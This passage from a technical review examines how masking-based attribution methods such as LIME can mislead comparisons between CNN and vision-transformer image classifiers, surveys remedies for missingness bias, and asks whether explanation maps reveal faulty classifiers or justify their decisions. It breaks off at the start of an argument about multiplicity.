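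In one example, the ResNet classified a picture of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. The ViT classified it as a flatworm or a sea slug. When half of the patches were removed at random from every image, the ResNet's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated categories, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, while the ViT's stayed spread over all categories. The ResNet's predictions were already largely irrelevant to the picture when a quarter of it was black. They changed quickly even when the least important patches were removed first, so the loss of evidence can't be the main cause of the changes.

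The result held for four other CNNs, including an InceptionV3 and a VGG-16, and for other fill colours. Blurring the patches instead of filling them with a colour reduced the bias, but a blurred patch still carries information, since people could often guess the category of a completely blurred image. The bias also shrank with very large patches.

In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) measured a ResNet-50's average accuracy as black patches gradually covered the whole image. Accuracy was higher when the most important patches were covered first (0.34) than when patches were covered in random order (0.18), presumably because scattered black squares look like a crossword and a solid black area does not. With quickshift superpixels, accuracy was lower when the most important were covered first (0.12) than in random order (0.40),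 as expected. LIME's usual superpixels therefore cause fewer problems than square patches, although Jain and colleagues found clear bias with superpixels too.

In their main comparison, Jain and colleagues removed patches by blacking them out for the ResNet and by deleting tokens for the ViT. In an appendix, they also tested the ViT with black squares. The black squares made it more biased than deleting tokens did, but still much less biased than the ResNet. Both the network and the way of removing patches therefore contributed to the difference in bias.

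### LIME maps that agree no better than chance

To see how the bias affects explanations, Jain and colleagues made LIME maps of the ResNet, changing only the arbitrary fill colour. They used eight colours: black, white, and the six strongest mixtures of red, green and blue. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they compared maps of the same picture and measured how far the top patches overlapped. The overlap was barely higher than for random maps, where two choices of 20 patches out of 196 have only about two in common.

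Some of this disagreement may be sampling noise, because 1,000 masks are not many for 196 patches. The ViT's maps with deleted tokens had to agree perfectly because no colour enters the calculation, so their agreement does not show that they are right.

An ablation test removes the patches that a map ranks highest and records how often the classifier's answer changes. If the map is good, the answer should change sooner than it would with a random map. For each network, Jain and colleagues compared its own LIME map, the LIME map of a copy trained from another seed, the LIME map of the other architecture, and a random map.

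For the ResNet, all four maps changed the answer about equally fast. For the ViT, its own map worked best, followed by the retrained copy's, while the ResNet's map and the random map had little effect. Even a correct map of the ResNet could fail this test, because the test also relies on black patches, which change the ResNet's answer wherever they are. The ResNet's map may therefore contain information about the ResNet that the test can't detect. The result shows that black patches cannot reveal which parts of the image this ResNet uses, whether they are used to make the map or to check it.

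The problem extends beyond LIME. Jain and colleagues also tested a method that uses gradients to search for the best mask, and its maps for the ResNet did no better than random ones either. The bias also affects simpler experiments. When they removed the people from 21,634 photographs and used the models to identify the other objects present, the ResNet's predictions changed more often than the ViT's. An analyst might have concluded that the ResNet relies on nearby people to recognise objects.

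### Two effects in one map

When an analyst masks region j, the change in the output has two parts:

f(x) − f(x₋ⱼ) = [f(x) − f°₋ⱼ] + [f°₋ⱼ − f(x₋ⱼ)]

Here f(x) is the output for the intact image, f(x₋ⱼ) is the output with a mask over region j, and f°₋ⱼ is the output the classifier would give if the region could be removed without a mask. The bracket containing f(x) is the effect of losing the region's content, and the bracket containing f(x₋ⱼ) is the effect of the mask. A perturbation method measures only the sum of these two effects.

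Suppose two classifiers' "dog" scores both fall by 0.3 when the dog's snout is absent and don't change when a piece of wall is absent. Covering any region with a grey patch lowers classifier A's score by another 0.05 and classifier B's by another 0.3. The snout then gets an importance score of 0.35 for A and 0.6 for B, and the wall gets 0.05 for A and 0.3 for B. B appears to use the wall, and someone comparing the explanations would conclude that the classifiers rely on different features, when they differ only in how much the patch itself lowers their scores.

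LIME's explanations can also be unreliable because its default masks hide so much of the image. If a network can no longer classify the image with that much hidden, most of the outputs to which LIME fits its formula depend little on what the image shows, and the formula's weights become small and erratic.

A map therefore reflects both what a classifier uses and how well it handles masked images, and architectures differ in both. f°₋ⱼ has no unique value, because there is no fact about what a photograph would look like with nothing in one place. Deleting tokens, painting in a plausible background and retraining the network are all substitutes for it, and they can give different results.

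Tolerance also depends on training. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested a ResNet-50 whose training included images with grey areas, and it handled grey patches far better than an ordinary ResNet-50. Transformers can also fail on masked images. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) fine-tuned a ViT to detect tumours in brain scans. In their example, it classified the full scan as "tumour" but switched to "healthy" when black patches covered irrelevant areas and left the tumour visible.

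### Very small pixel sets

The same reasoning applies to the ConvNeXt and EVA models for which ReX found minimal sufficient sets of only about 5% of the image. A network can return the original class from 5% of the pixels only if it still works on an image that is 95% blank. Kelly and colleagues note that nearly all of ReX's test images are unlike anything in the training data, and that the size of the set seems to be a good indicator of how robust a model is to such images. They also suggest that other fill values might affect the models differently.

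This is another reason to doubt that the small sets are a sign of overfitting. A small set shows only that a few pixels are enough when everything else is blank, not that the network ignores the rest of an intact photograph. Inception may likewise need large sets because blank surroundings disturb it, rather than because it normally combines evidence from a wider area. Repeating the search with blurred or painted-in surroundings would help separate these explanations, because in the work on sub-explanations the fill alone changed which network had the smaller sets.

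The size of a sufficient set also depends on the tool used to find it. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) reports that, for the same three models and the same fill value, ReX's pixel ranking gave sufficient sets averaging about 4% of the image, while LIME's gave about 14%. This difference is almost as large as the gap between EVA and Inception. The choice of tool can't have caused that gap, because ReX produced the sets for both models. However, set sizes from different tools are not comparable.

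### Retraining with masked images

The most direct remedy is to train the networks on masked images. Jain and colleagues retrained both networks with half of the patches missing from the training images. The ResNet's predictions then stayed the same until many more patches were removed, and its own LIME map did best in the ablation test. The ViT with deleted tokens behaved much as before. This supports the view that the ResNet's earlier failure came from the black patches rather than from LIME's formula.

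But the retrained ResNet is a different classifier and may rely on different features. Retraining is reasonable for someone still developing a model or comparing two designs in general. It does not explain the decisions of a classifier already in use.

Even a classifier familiar with the mask's colour can get clues from its shape. For example, a mask in the shape of sunglasses can reveal that it hides sunglasses. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested this by covering the object in each image with a mask of exactly its shape, then cutting the mask into quarters and swapping the diagonally opposite ones. This kept the covered area the same but changed the outline. For categories with a distinctive outline, the ResNet did unexpectedly well when the mask had the object's shape. The version trained with grey areas still did so for sunglasses and megaliths. An analyst would then underestimate how much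 the classifier depends on the object, because the mask's outline still helps identify it.

The fill colour can also cause the opposite error, making the hidden region seem more important than it is. With black masks, the ResNet often mistook a prairie grouse for a black grouse, and a bee-eater for a kite or a vulture.

### Layer masking

Balasubramanian and Feizi developed layer masking to give CNNs something like the ViT's deleted tokens, without retraining. The mask travels through the network together with the image. At each convolutional layer, the method

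1. sets the hidden cells to zero and fills those next to the visible area with the average of their visible neighbours;
2. applies the layer's filters as usual;
3. marks an output cell as visible if at least one visible cell lay under the filter, and as hidden otherwise.

At the end, the network averages each feature map over the visible positions only. The filling in step 1 avoids a sharp edge between the picture and the zeros. Many filters would respond strongly to such an edge.

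With layer masking, a ResNet-50 was still over 70% accurate on ImageNet when half of the patches were missing. The table shows its average accuracy as random regions are removed, and two measures of its LIME maps with 16×16 patches. The first is its accuracy after the 20 highest-ranked patches are greyed out, where lower is better. The second is the cosine similarity between the map and an outline of the object.

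| Way of hiding | Accuracy, superpixels disappear | Accuracy, patches disappear | Accuracy without LIME's top 20 patches | Similarity of map to object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| Grey | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Layer masking | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The last column gives an idea of how much the method alone can change an explanation. The ResNet's maps have almost nothing to do with the object when black patches are used, but are clearly related to it with layer masking, even though the network and images are the same. Someone who compared the black-patch maps with a ViT's might have concluded that the ViT relies on objects and the ResNet on the background. A map that matches the object isn't necessarily correct, since the network may really use the background. The ablation score is better evidence because it depends on the network's own behaviour,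 although the test still uses grey patches.

Transformers handled missing patches better than the ResNet even when the ResNet used layer masking. Layer masking and deleting tokens both change the calculation inside the network, so explanations that use either method are no longer model-agnostic.

### Painting in a plausible background

Inpainting needs no access to the classifier. A second network fills the hidden area with plausible content, so the classifier receives what looks like an ordinary photograph. Lindl and colleagues' method, LILI, is LIME with an inpainting network called LaMa. It also extends each mask by a few pixels, because superpixels often leave a thin rim of the object uncovered, from which LaMa can rebuild the whole object. In one picture, LaMa restored three rose hips that the mask was supposed to remove, but filled the area with background when the mask was larger.

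LILI's altered images were much closer to real ones than those made with LIME's usual mean colours. The Fréchet inception distance, which compares the features an Inception network computes for two sets of images, was 6.7 for LILI and 30.5 for mean colours. An earlier method with an older inpainting network scored 56.5, worse than mean colours, so the quality of the inpainting matters a great deal.

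The explanations themselves improved less. Lindl and colleagues cropped each image to the region that the map marked as important and computed

log(max(a, 0.05)) − log(p)

where a is the crop's share of the image and p is the probability that the classifier gives the original class for the enlarged crop. A lower score means that a smaller crop keeps more of the probability. The average was −1.82 for LILI with masks extended by 3 pixels and −1.63 for LIME. At equal probability, this corresponds to a crop about 17% smaller. The scores varied much more than that from image to image, and the test covered only 100 images and one classifier, InceptionV3. LILI's maps were also slightly less repeatable than LIME's (0.85 against 0.89), and each took about 12 seconds instead of 4.

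A clear advantage of inpainting for comparing architectures is that every classifier can receive exactly the same realistic images. But inpainting also adds new errors. If the inpainting network tends to restore a dog's snout after it is removed, the snout will seem unimportant for every classifier. Classifiers may also respond differently to traces of inpainting that people do not notice. Nobody has yet shown that LILI makes maps of different architectures more comparable.

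### Correcting the outputs

Another remedy corrects the network's outputs without changing the images or the network itself. In *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) found that classifiers systematically give unreliable probabilities for the altered images that explanation methods use, and proved that this harms the explanations. In a workshop version, *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-Based Explanations*, they reported that explanations of recalibrated vision models matched the actual locations of objects more closely.

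Sridhar and colleagues address the shift towards particular classes. They measure missingness bias as

Σ_c p′_c · ln(p′_c / p_c)

where p_c is the share of intact images that the classifier assigns to class c, and p′_c is the share of masked images. The result is 0 if the shares are equal. For two classes that are equally common on intact images, it is 0.19 if masking raises the share of "healthy" answers from 50% to 80%. The measure misses errors that balance out. If masking turned every "healthy" into "tumour" and the reverse, the shares would stay at 50% and the bias would be 0.

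Their method, MCal, adds one linear step, Wz + b, after the network, where z is the list of logits. Training chooses the matrix W and the vector b so that the corrected output for a masked image matches the class the network predicted for the intact image. The training problem is convex, so any minimum it reaches is a global minimum. MCal works best with a separate correction for each share of hidden patches.

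On chest X-rays, a ViT's bias was 0.170 with black patches. It fell to 0.097 with patches in the dataset's average colour, to 0.027 after retraining with masked images, and to 0.009 with MCal. On brain scans, retraining did better than MCal. LIME and SHAP also ranked the features of brain scans better after the correction, and the classifier's accuracy on intact images did not fall.

The X-ray experiment included a version of the ViT that leaves out the hidden patches, much as Jain and colleagues did, but its bias was still 0.150. Removing tokens solved the problem for ImageNet photographs but did little for this medical classifier, so it isn't a neutral reference for every network.

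MCal takes little compute and works on a black-box network as long as the logits are available. But it is trained to predict the original class for every masked image, even when the mask covers the tumour. The correction may therefore push predictions for those images back towards "tumour" and make the tumour seem less important than it is. MCal can also overfit when there are many classes, since 1,000 classes require about a million constants. Sridhar and colleagues recommend a simpler correction or a penalty in that case. They tested only one vision architecture, so it is unknown how well MCal reduces differences between architectures.

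### Removing a part without a mask

All these remedies share the problem that nobody knows the true importance of a region in a real photograph. *FunnyBirds* (2023) describes a benchmark of computer-generated birds that largely avoids this problem. The benchmark has 50,000 training and 500 test images of 50 invented species, which differ in their beaks, wings, feet, eyes and tails. Because software draws the birds, a researcher can redraw a bird without its tail, with the background visible where the tail was. The drop in the classifier's output then directly measures the tail's importance, without a grey patch or an inpainting network. Every complete bird has all five parts, so removing one never turns it into another species.

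A researcher can make a LIME map of the original picture, add up the scores within each part, and compare the totals with the measured drops. Repeating this for a CNN and a transformer shows whether LIME works equally well on both. If it ranks the parts correctly for only one of them, a difference between their maps is partly LIME's error. The method that does best on one network may not do best on another, so each architecture needs its own test. A bird without a beak may still be unusual to a classifier, and success on cartoon birds does not guarantee success on photographs.

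### Checks for a comparison of two architectures

Before crediting a difference between two maps to the classifiers, an analyst should check the following points.

1. **Same conditions.** Both classifiers should receive the same images, regions, masks and fill values, at the same resolution where possible. Each should explain the same kind of output, either logits or probabilities.
2. **Repeated runs.** The analyst should explain each classifier several times with new random masks, and add masks until the maps settle. The difference between the classifiers has to be clearly larger than the difference between two runs on one of them. This should hold for the ranking of the top regions as well as for the scores.
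3. **Another segmentation.** The difference should survive a change from superpixels to a grid, and from large regions to smaller ones.
4. **Behaviour on masked images.** Before looking at any map, the analyst should record each classifier's accuracy and its most frequent answers with 10%, 25% and 50% of the image hidden. If one classifier starts to answer "crossword puzzle", its maps at that level are not fit for comparison.
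5. **Another fill.** The difference should appear with at least two very different fills, such as grey and inpainting. A difference that exists only with black patches is probably a difference in tolerance.
6. **Fidelity and ablation.** The surrogate should fit both classifiers reasonably well on fresh masks. Each classifier's own map should also beat a random map, and preferably the other classifier's map, in an ablation test with a fill that the classifier tolerates.
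7. **Several trained copies.** For a claim about a design and not just about two particular networks, the difference has to exceed the variation between training runs, and the training data and recipe have to match.
8. **A test without masks.** If the maps suggest that one network uses the tail and the other the beak, the analyst should edit or redraw some images to change only the tail or only the beak, then see whether the outputs change as the maps predict.

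## Can explanations reveal a faulty classifier or help choose between two?

Explanations can help people find a fault in a classifier if the fault shows up as a visible region and people know, or can easily guess, what to look for. They help much less when the classifier relies on a cue that nobody suspects. A sensible-looking map is weak evidence that a classifier is sound, even if the map passes every check for errors in the explanation method.

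### The husky and the wolf

The best-known evidence that explanations can reveal a faulty classifier comes from the original LIME paper. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, then fitted a logistic regression to features from an early layer of an Inception network. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal's colour or pose.

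Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning saw ten of the classifier's predictions. Eight were right, and the two errors were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing LIME maps of the same photographs.

| | Before the maps | After the maps |
|---|---|---|
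| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The task was easy because the researchers had planted a fault that drove every prediction and filled a large part of the picture, and both errors pointed to it. Nearly half of the students mentioned snow before they saw any map. No control group looked at the photographs twice without maps, so a second look may account for part of the change.

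Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, added the missing controls. Their 1,150 online participants first studied a classifier's answers to some images. Some participants saw attribution maps with these images, some saw no maps, and some saw a map of eye-catching regions that contained no information about the classifier. All of them then predicted the classifier's answers to new images without any maps. As *Sparks of Explainability* explains, the classifier was right on half of the images, so a participant who always named the true category would score 50%. The table shows the share of correct predictions in the last of three sessions.

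| Maps during the study phase | Husky or wolf | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 79% | 59% |
| Uninformative | 61% | 80% | 49% |
| Occlusion | 78% | 83% | 55% |
| SmoothGrad | 78% | 86% | 61% |
| Grad-CAM | 84% | 82% | 54% |

The maps clearly helped people understand the snow classifier, and occlusion, which is model-agnostic, helped about as much as SmoothGrad. The maps helped less with leaves, where non-experts do not know what to look for. In the ImageNet task, people had to work out why an accurate network fails on some images, and none of the six methods tested did better than showing no maps across the three sessions combined. The usual measures of a map's faithfulness did not predict which methods would help people.

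### Choosing the better of two text classifiers

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether lay people can choose between two classifiers. One was their classifier for messages about Christianity and atheism, which relied on words like "Posting". The other was trained on the same messages with many of those words removed. Anyone choosing by accuracy on held-out messages would have picked the original classifier (94.0% against 88.6%), but it was less accurate on web pages about the two subjects that the researchers had collected separately (57.3% against 69.0%).

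The participants knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning. They saw explanations from both classifiers side by side, for six messages with at most six highlighted words each. There were 100 participants for each way of choosing the messages and words. Most identified the better classifier in every condition, and they did best with LIME and a method called submodular pick, which chooses messages whose explanations together cover the most important words. The importance of word j is

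Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ|)

where Wᵢⱼ is the weight of word j in the explanation of message i. Submodular pick adds messages one at a time, each time choosing the one that most increases the total importance of the words covered.

This experiment doesn't carry over easily to images, because "Posting" is the same feature in every message, while the seventeenth superpixel may be a nose in one photograph and sky in the next. Ribeiro and colleagues left the image version of submodular pick to future work. The fault was also easy to recognise, since readers need no training to see that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism. Nobody had planted the fault, but the researchers knew about it and had built the second classifier to avoid it.

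### A cue that nobody suspects

An auditor usually doesn't know which fault to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this situation with networks that estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and identify dog breeds. They added a cue to the training images of one category: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they measured

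S = P(class of x with the cue = j | class of x without the cue ≠ j)

where j is the category that had the cue in training. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue switched its answer to j more than 85% of the time, and as sound if every cue did so less than 10% of the time.

They then compared attribution maps using a measure of visual similarity that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. The table shows the range of average scores for the hospital tag across four gradient-based methods and the three tasks.

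| Maps compared | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Faulty network on images with the tag, and a map of the tag alone | 0.47–0.88 |
| Sound network on images with the tag, and a map of the tag alone | 0.41–0.81 |
| Faulty and sound networks on images without the tag | 0.32–0.75 |

The first row shows that the maps highlight the tag if the analyst explains an image that contains it. But the values in the second row are nearly as high, so the maps also highlight the tag when the network doesn't use it. An analyst who sees a highlighted tag can't tell from the map alone whether the network relies on it.

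The third row concerns an analyst who has no images with the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not reveal the fault, but the evidence for this is weaker than they suggest. Three of the four methods scored 0.42 or less, around the level they call weak similarity, so the maps of the two networks did differ. However, separately trained copies of a sound network also have different maps, and an analyst with only one classifier has no sound copy to compare it with.

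None of the methods reliably revealed the background blur, even to someone looking for it. The study did not test LIME, but LIME would probably not reliably reveal blur either, because a blurred patch already looks much like the mean colour that LIME replaces it with by default.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a model before. Only one of the two groups knew about the possible cues. Besides SmoothGrad maps, the study included TCAV, which measures how much a network depends on a user-defined concept, and a method that lists the most influential training images. The table shows the median ratings.

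| Explanation | Sound, cues unknown | Faulty, cues unknown | Sound, cues known | Faulty, cues known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

SmoothGrad maps made people less enthusiastic about the faulty classifier, but they still gave it a rating of 3, which is not a rejection. Only people who were given TCAV explanations and already knew about the cues tended to reject it.

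*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more favourable, arguing that some explanations may be effective even for unknown cues. It proposes a score for comparing all types of explainer on this task. A good score would show that an explainer's output contains useful information, but a person looking at the maps might still miss it.

### Catching individual mistakes

A classifier without a systematic fault still makes mistakes, and developers often present maps as a way for users to notice them. Recent controlled studies provide little evidence that this works. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people solved visual puzzles in three stages: alone, after seeing an AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation, which was either an occlusion heat map or a written rationale. Accuracy rose from 37% to 50% with the AI's answer,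 then stayed about the same (49%) with the explanation. Confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, hardly changed with the answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 with the explanation.

In a second experiment with 100 people, neither heat maps nor any other addition to the AI's answer significantly improved accuracy. Each condition had only 20 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. It also used abstract puzzles, so the result may not apply to photographs.

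The results in medicine are similar. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, found that clinicians generally rate heat maps well, but the most rigorous studies are less favourable. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time when working alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and SmoothGrad maps. When an explanation led them to change a decision, 31% of the changes were wrong.

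*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a much larger benefit. Three radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% with Grad-CAM maps, and they read the scans about 25% faster. But each had first assessed the same scans without maps, so familiarity may explain some or all of the improvement.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested saliency maps without human readers. They trained a DenseNet-121 and a ViT to detect 14 findings in chest X-rays from one hospital, then tested both models on X-rays from that hospital, Stanford and Hanoi. They scored each map's plausibility by dividing the share of the attribution inside the chest by the chest's share of the image. If plausible maps indicate correct answers, correct detections should score higher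 than false alarms. The table shows how often a correct detection outscored a false alarm when the two were compared in pairs for DenseNet, where chance is 0.5. The LIME figures come from at most 500 X-rays per site.

| Score | Training hospital | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's confidence | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Plausibility of Grad-CAM map | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Plausibility of LIME map | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.60 |

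Confidence modestly predicted errors at all three sites. For the network that wasn't a ViT, the plausibility of LIME maps didn't help predict errors at the training hospital, was misleading at Stanford and helped somewhat in Hanoi. For the ViT, the plausibility of LIME and SHAP maps predicted errors at close to chance level at every site. At the training hospital, adding the plausibility of Grad-CAM maps to an error detector based on confidence improved it by at most 0.011 for either network.

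A confident false alarm, like a correct detection, comes from strong evidence in the chest. The measure is coarse because it ignores where in the chest the attribution lies, and a radiologist might notice more. But the study gives no reason to trust an X-ray classifier's answer more when the map falls on the lungs.

### Pixels that mean nothing to people

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which accurate classifiers have maps that look like nonsense. For each CIFAR-10 image, they repeatedly removed the pixel whose removal lowered the network's confidence least, until only 5% of the pixels were left. Networks trained on whole images classified these remnants almost as accurately as the originals. A ResNet18 was right on 95.2% of whole images and 94.8% of remnants. Four people classified a sample of the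 remnants with only 19% accuracy, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

On ImageNet, an Inception v3 network needed only 9% of an image's pixels on average to classify it with 90% confidence. In a pizza image, these pixels were mostly on the edge of the plate and the table. In a panda image, they included bamboo, and in a traffic light image, they were in the sky. Carter and colleagues also trained new Inception networks on images with 90% of the pixels masked. These networks were 71.4% accurate on test images masked in the same way, compared with 77.5% for the original network on whole images.

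The pixels therefore contain patterns that predict the category throughout the dataset, not just patterns that work because of a quirk of one network. Some of the information may lie in which pixels the method selected. But there are many predictive patterns, and a second ResNet18 trained in the same way classified only 26% of the first one's remnants correctly.

Carter and colleagues also found that the sets of pixels sufficient for high confidence were smaller for wrong answers than for right ones. Kelly and colleagues found the reverse with ReX. The studies used different images and definitions of "sufficient", so an analyst can't treat either a small or a large set as a general warning sign.

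### Why a good map and a good classifier can come apart

A map can look sensible even when the classifier is unsound. It shows which region matters but not which property of that region, so the VGG networks could track a picture's quality instead of its authenticity without the map revealing it. The image may also lack the cue that misleads the classifier. Finally, *Feature salience* (2026) argues that attribution maps highlight what stands out visually rather than what is informative for the task. Brain lesions, for instance, often contrast with the tissue around them, so a map may highlight a lesion for that reason alone.

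A map can also look odd even though the classifier is sound. Noise or missingness bias may have distorted the map, or the classifier may use valid evidence that people overlook. An odd map can also correctly show that a classifier uses patterns like those in the CIFAR-10 remnants. Such a classifier is accurate as long as new images resemble the dataset. Carter and colleagues warn that an explanation method designed to agree with human expectations would hide these patterns.

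### Five pictures of fruit

Many applied papers treat a sensible map as proof of reliability. In *Understanding the black-box*, Qamar and Bawany (2023) trained classifiers built on VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet50 to recognise 131 kinds of fruit and vegetable, and reported accuracies of 97.1%, 93.6% and 98.1%. They used LIME to explain each classifier's predictions for five images: a banana, a small pineapple, an apple, a green pepper and a strawberry. For each image, they highlighted the superpixel with the largest weight. They judged these superpixels suitable and concluded that the predictions "can be trusted".

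That conclusion doesn't follow, because every picture in the dataset shows a single fruit or vegetable on a white background, which leaves a classifier almost nothing to use except the item itself. A classifier that relied on colour alone could produce the same maps and would still fail on photos of a market stall. Qamar and Bawany also chose only images that all three classifiers had identified correctly, so the maps could reveal nothing about errors. Five images is also a very small sample. If a harmful cue occurred in 10% of images, five random ones would all lack it 59% of the time.

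Qamar and Bawany declared all three classifiers trustworthy, although one map surprised them and they called the superpixel it highlighted for MobileNetV2 on the banana "abstruse". They had used only 150 masks, so repeating LIME with more would have shown whether this result was noise. If the same superpixel still stood out, they could have edited the picture to find out what the network was responding to.

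### Seals on black ice

In *On Thin Ice*, Zhou, Aghakishiyeva and colleagues (2025) trained a detector to find harbour seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay, Alaska, and wanted to know whether it responded to the seals or to their surroundings. In 76 test images with 132 marked seals, the highest point of the LIME map fell on a seal in 92% of cases, but only about half of the stronger attribution lay within the boxes around the seals.

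They then altered the regions that mattered most for each detection. Masking these regions made the detector miss the seal 97% of the time, compared with 80% for replacing them with noise and only 21% for blurring them. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the detector relies on the outline and overall form of the body. The test could have refuted this conclusion, because a detector that used only the surrounding ice would have kept finding the masked seals. The researchers acknowledge that a mask can disturb a detector wherever it is, so a control that masked an equal area of ice would have made the test stronger.

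They also examined the false alarms and found that black ice caused several of them. In those cases, the maps were bright on the ice itself. They suggest adding more pictures of black ice without seals to the training data. The maps added only a little here, because the detector had already drawn a box around the ice. But anyone can test the suggestion by retraining the detector and counting the false alarms on new pictures of black ice.

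### Measuring influence outside the object

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, turned the suspicion that a classifier relies on the background into a number. They remove one of a ViT's 196 tokens at a time and record how far the probability of the correct class falls. Removing tokens avoids the missingness bias that a mask can cause, though it limits the method to transformers. They then compare the results with a hand-drawn box around the object:

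M-TSI = (largest fall from a token outside the box) / (largest fall from a token inside it)

A value above 1 means that the most influential token lies outside the object. A second index, A-TSI, compares the average falls instead.

The comparison covered three ViT-B/16 networks, pretrained with labels, with DINO (which uses a form of distillation without labels), and with MAE (which reconstructs hidden parts of images). On 26,317 ImageNet pictures that all three classified correctly, the average M-TSI was 0.64 for the network pretrained with labels, 0.35 for DINO and 0.68 for MAE. The networks had the same architecture, so their training affected how much they relied on the surroundings. On pictures that at least one network got wrong, the averages were higher, at 0.94, 0.83 and 0.84 respectively.

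Kang and colleagues used high scores to find pictures in which a watermark was the most influential part, and categories such as "ping-pong ball" and "puck", in which the object is tiny and the networks rely on the players or the setting. But a score can also be high because the box covers the wrong part of the picture. M-TSI also tends to be higher for small objects because more tokens lie outside the box, which gives more chances for one of them to have a large effect. A-TSI, the average, was instead lowest for the smallest objects among the correctly classified pictures. Removing one token at a time can also miss evidence that another token duplicates.

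### From a map to a test

Explanations are therefore most useful in an assessment for suggesting hypotheses. If a map highlights snow, for example, the classifier may call a husky in snow a wolf. An analyst can test this by editing snow into pictures of huskies, or by collecting new pictures of huskies in snow, and counting the answers that change. This is the score S that Adebayo and colleagues used to confirm the faults in their classifiers, and it requires only the classifier's outputs. An analyst can also use an explanation to change the training data. Ribeiro and colleagues showed lay people the words that the worse text classifier relied on, according to LIME, and asked them which to delete. The participants chose words that seemed unrelated to the subject, and retraining without those words made the classifier more accurate on the separate web pages.

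To choose between two classifiers, an analyst can test both on examples in which the suspected cue is no longer associated with the category. The web pages were such examples for the text classifiers. About 130 pages would be enough to make the gap between 57.3% and 69.0% accuracy twice its standard error, if the two classifiers' errors were independent. Explanations help before such examples exist by suggesting which ones to collect.

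Maps from wrong and uncertain predictions are useful for forming hypotheses about a classifier's faults, but some faults will not appear in any map. The DenseNet that Chapagai and colleagues tested detected less than 1% of oedema cases at Stanford, compared with 42% at the training hospital. It still ranked X-rays with oedema above those without it reasonably well, but the cut-off chosen at the training hospital was wrong for Stanford. Testing a classifier on a sample of local X-rays with reliable labels reveals this fault without an explanation map.

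## Can an explanation justify a classifier's decision or its use?

An explanation can help justify a classifier's decision, but an attribution map alone is never a justification. It shows, at best, what the classifier responded to. Whether that was a good reason for the decision depends on facts outside the classifier, and whether anyone should use the classifier depends mainly on how often it is right. A map is even weaker as a justification when equally accurate classifiers have different maps for the same image.

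### Three claims about one X-ray

Suppose that a patient arrives at an emergency department short of breath. A classifier gives the chest X-ray a probability of 0.82 for oedema (fluid in the lungs), the cut-off is 0.5, and the triage system sends the patient to the heart unit. The patient suspects pneumonia and asks for an explanation. The hospital produces a LIME map that highlights the lower part of the right lung. It could now make three different claims:

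| Claim | What would support it | What the LIME map adds |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier responded to the lower right lung | Tests in which the output changes when that area changes | A first estimate |
| This was a good ground for "oedema" | Medical knowledge, and other facts about the patient | The location, but not what the classifier picked up there |
| The hospital is right to use the classifier | Error rates on its own patients, the harm each error does, and the alternatives | Very little |

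The first claim explains the decision, the second justifies it, and the third justifies the use of the system. One can be true while another is false. Haze in one lung can mean pneumonia as well as oedema, so a map that correctly shows the classifier relied on haze may reveal only weak evidence for oedema. If the classifier had instead responded to a label that staff put on X-rays taken in bed, a map highlighting the label would both explain the decision and discredit it.

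A justified decision can also be wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish two standards of correctness. Let p(x) be the true probability of the condition given the information x, and τ the cut-off that the decision maker has accepted. A decision is epistemically correct if it is "yes" when p(x) > τ and "no" otherwise. It is normatively correct if it matches the person's actual condition. If seven in ten patients with similar X-rays have oedema, diagnosing it in all ten is epistemically correct at a cut-off of 0.5, but normatively incorrect for three of them. A LIME map describes how the classifier arrives at its estimate of p(x), not whether the estimate is right.

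### The argument from multiplicity

Suppose that the hospital had a second classifier, just as accurate, which also answers "oedema" but whose map highlights the outline of the heart. The argument from multiplicity then runs as follows:

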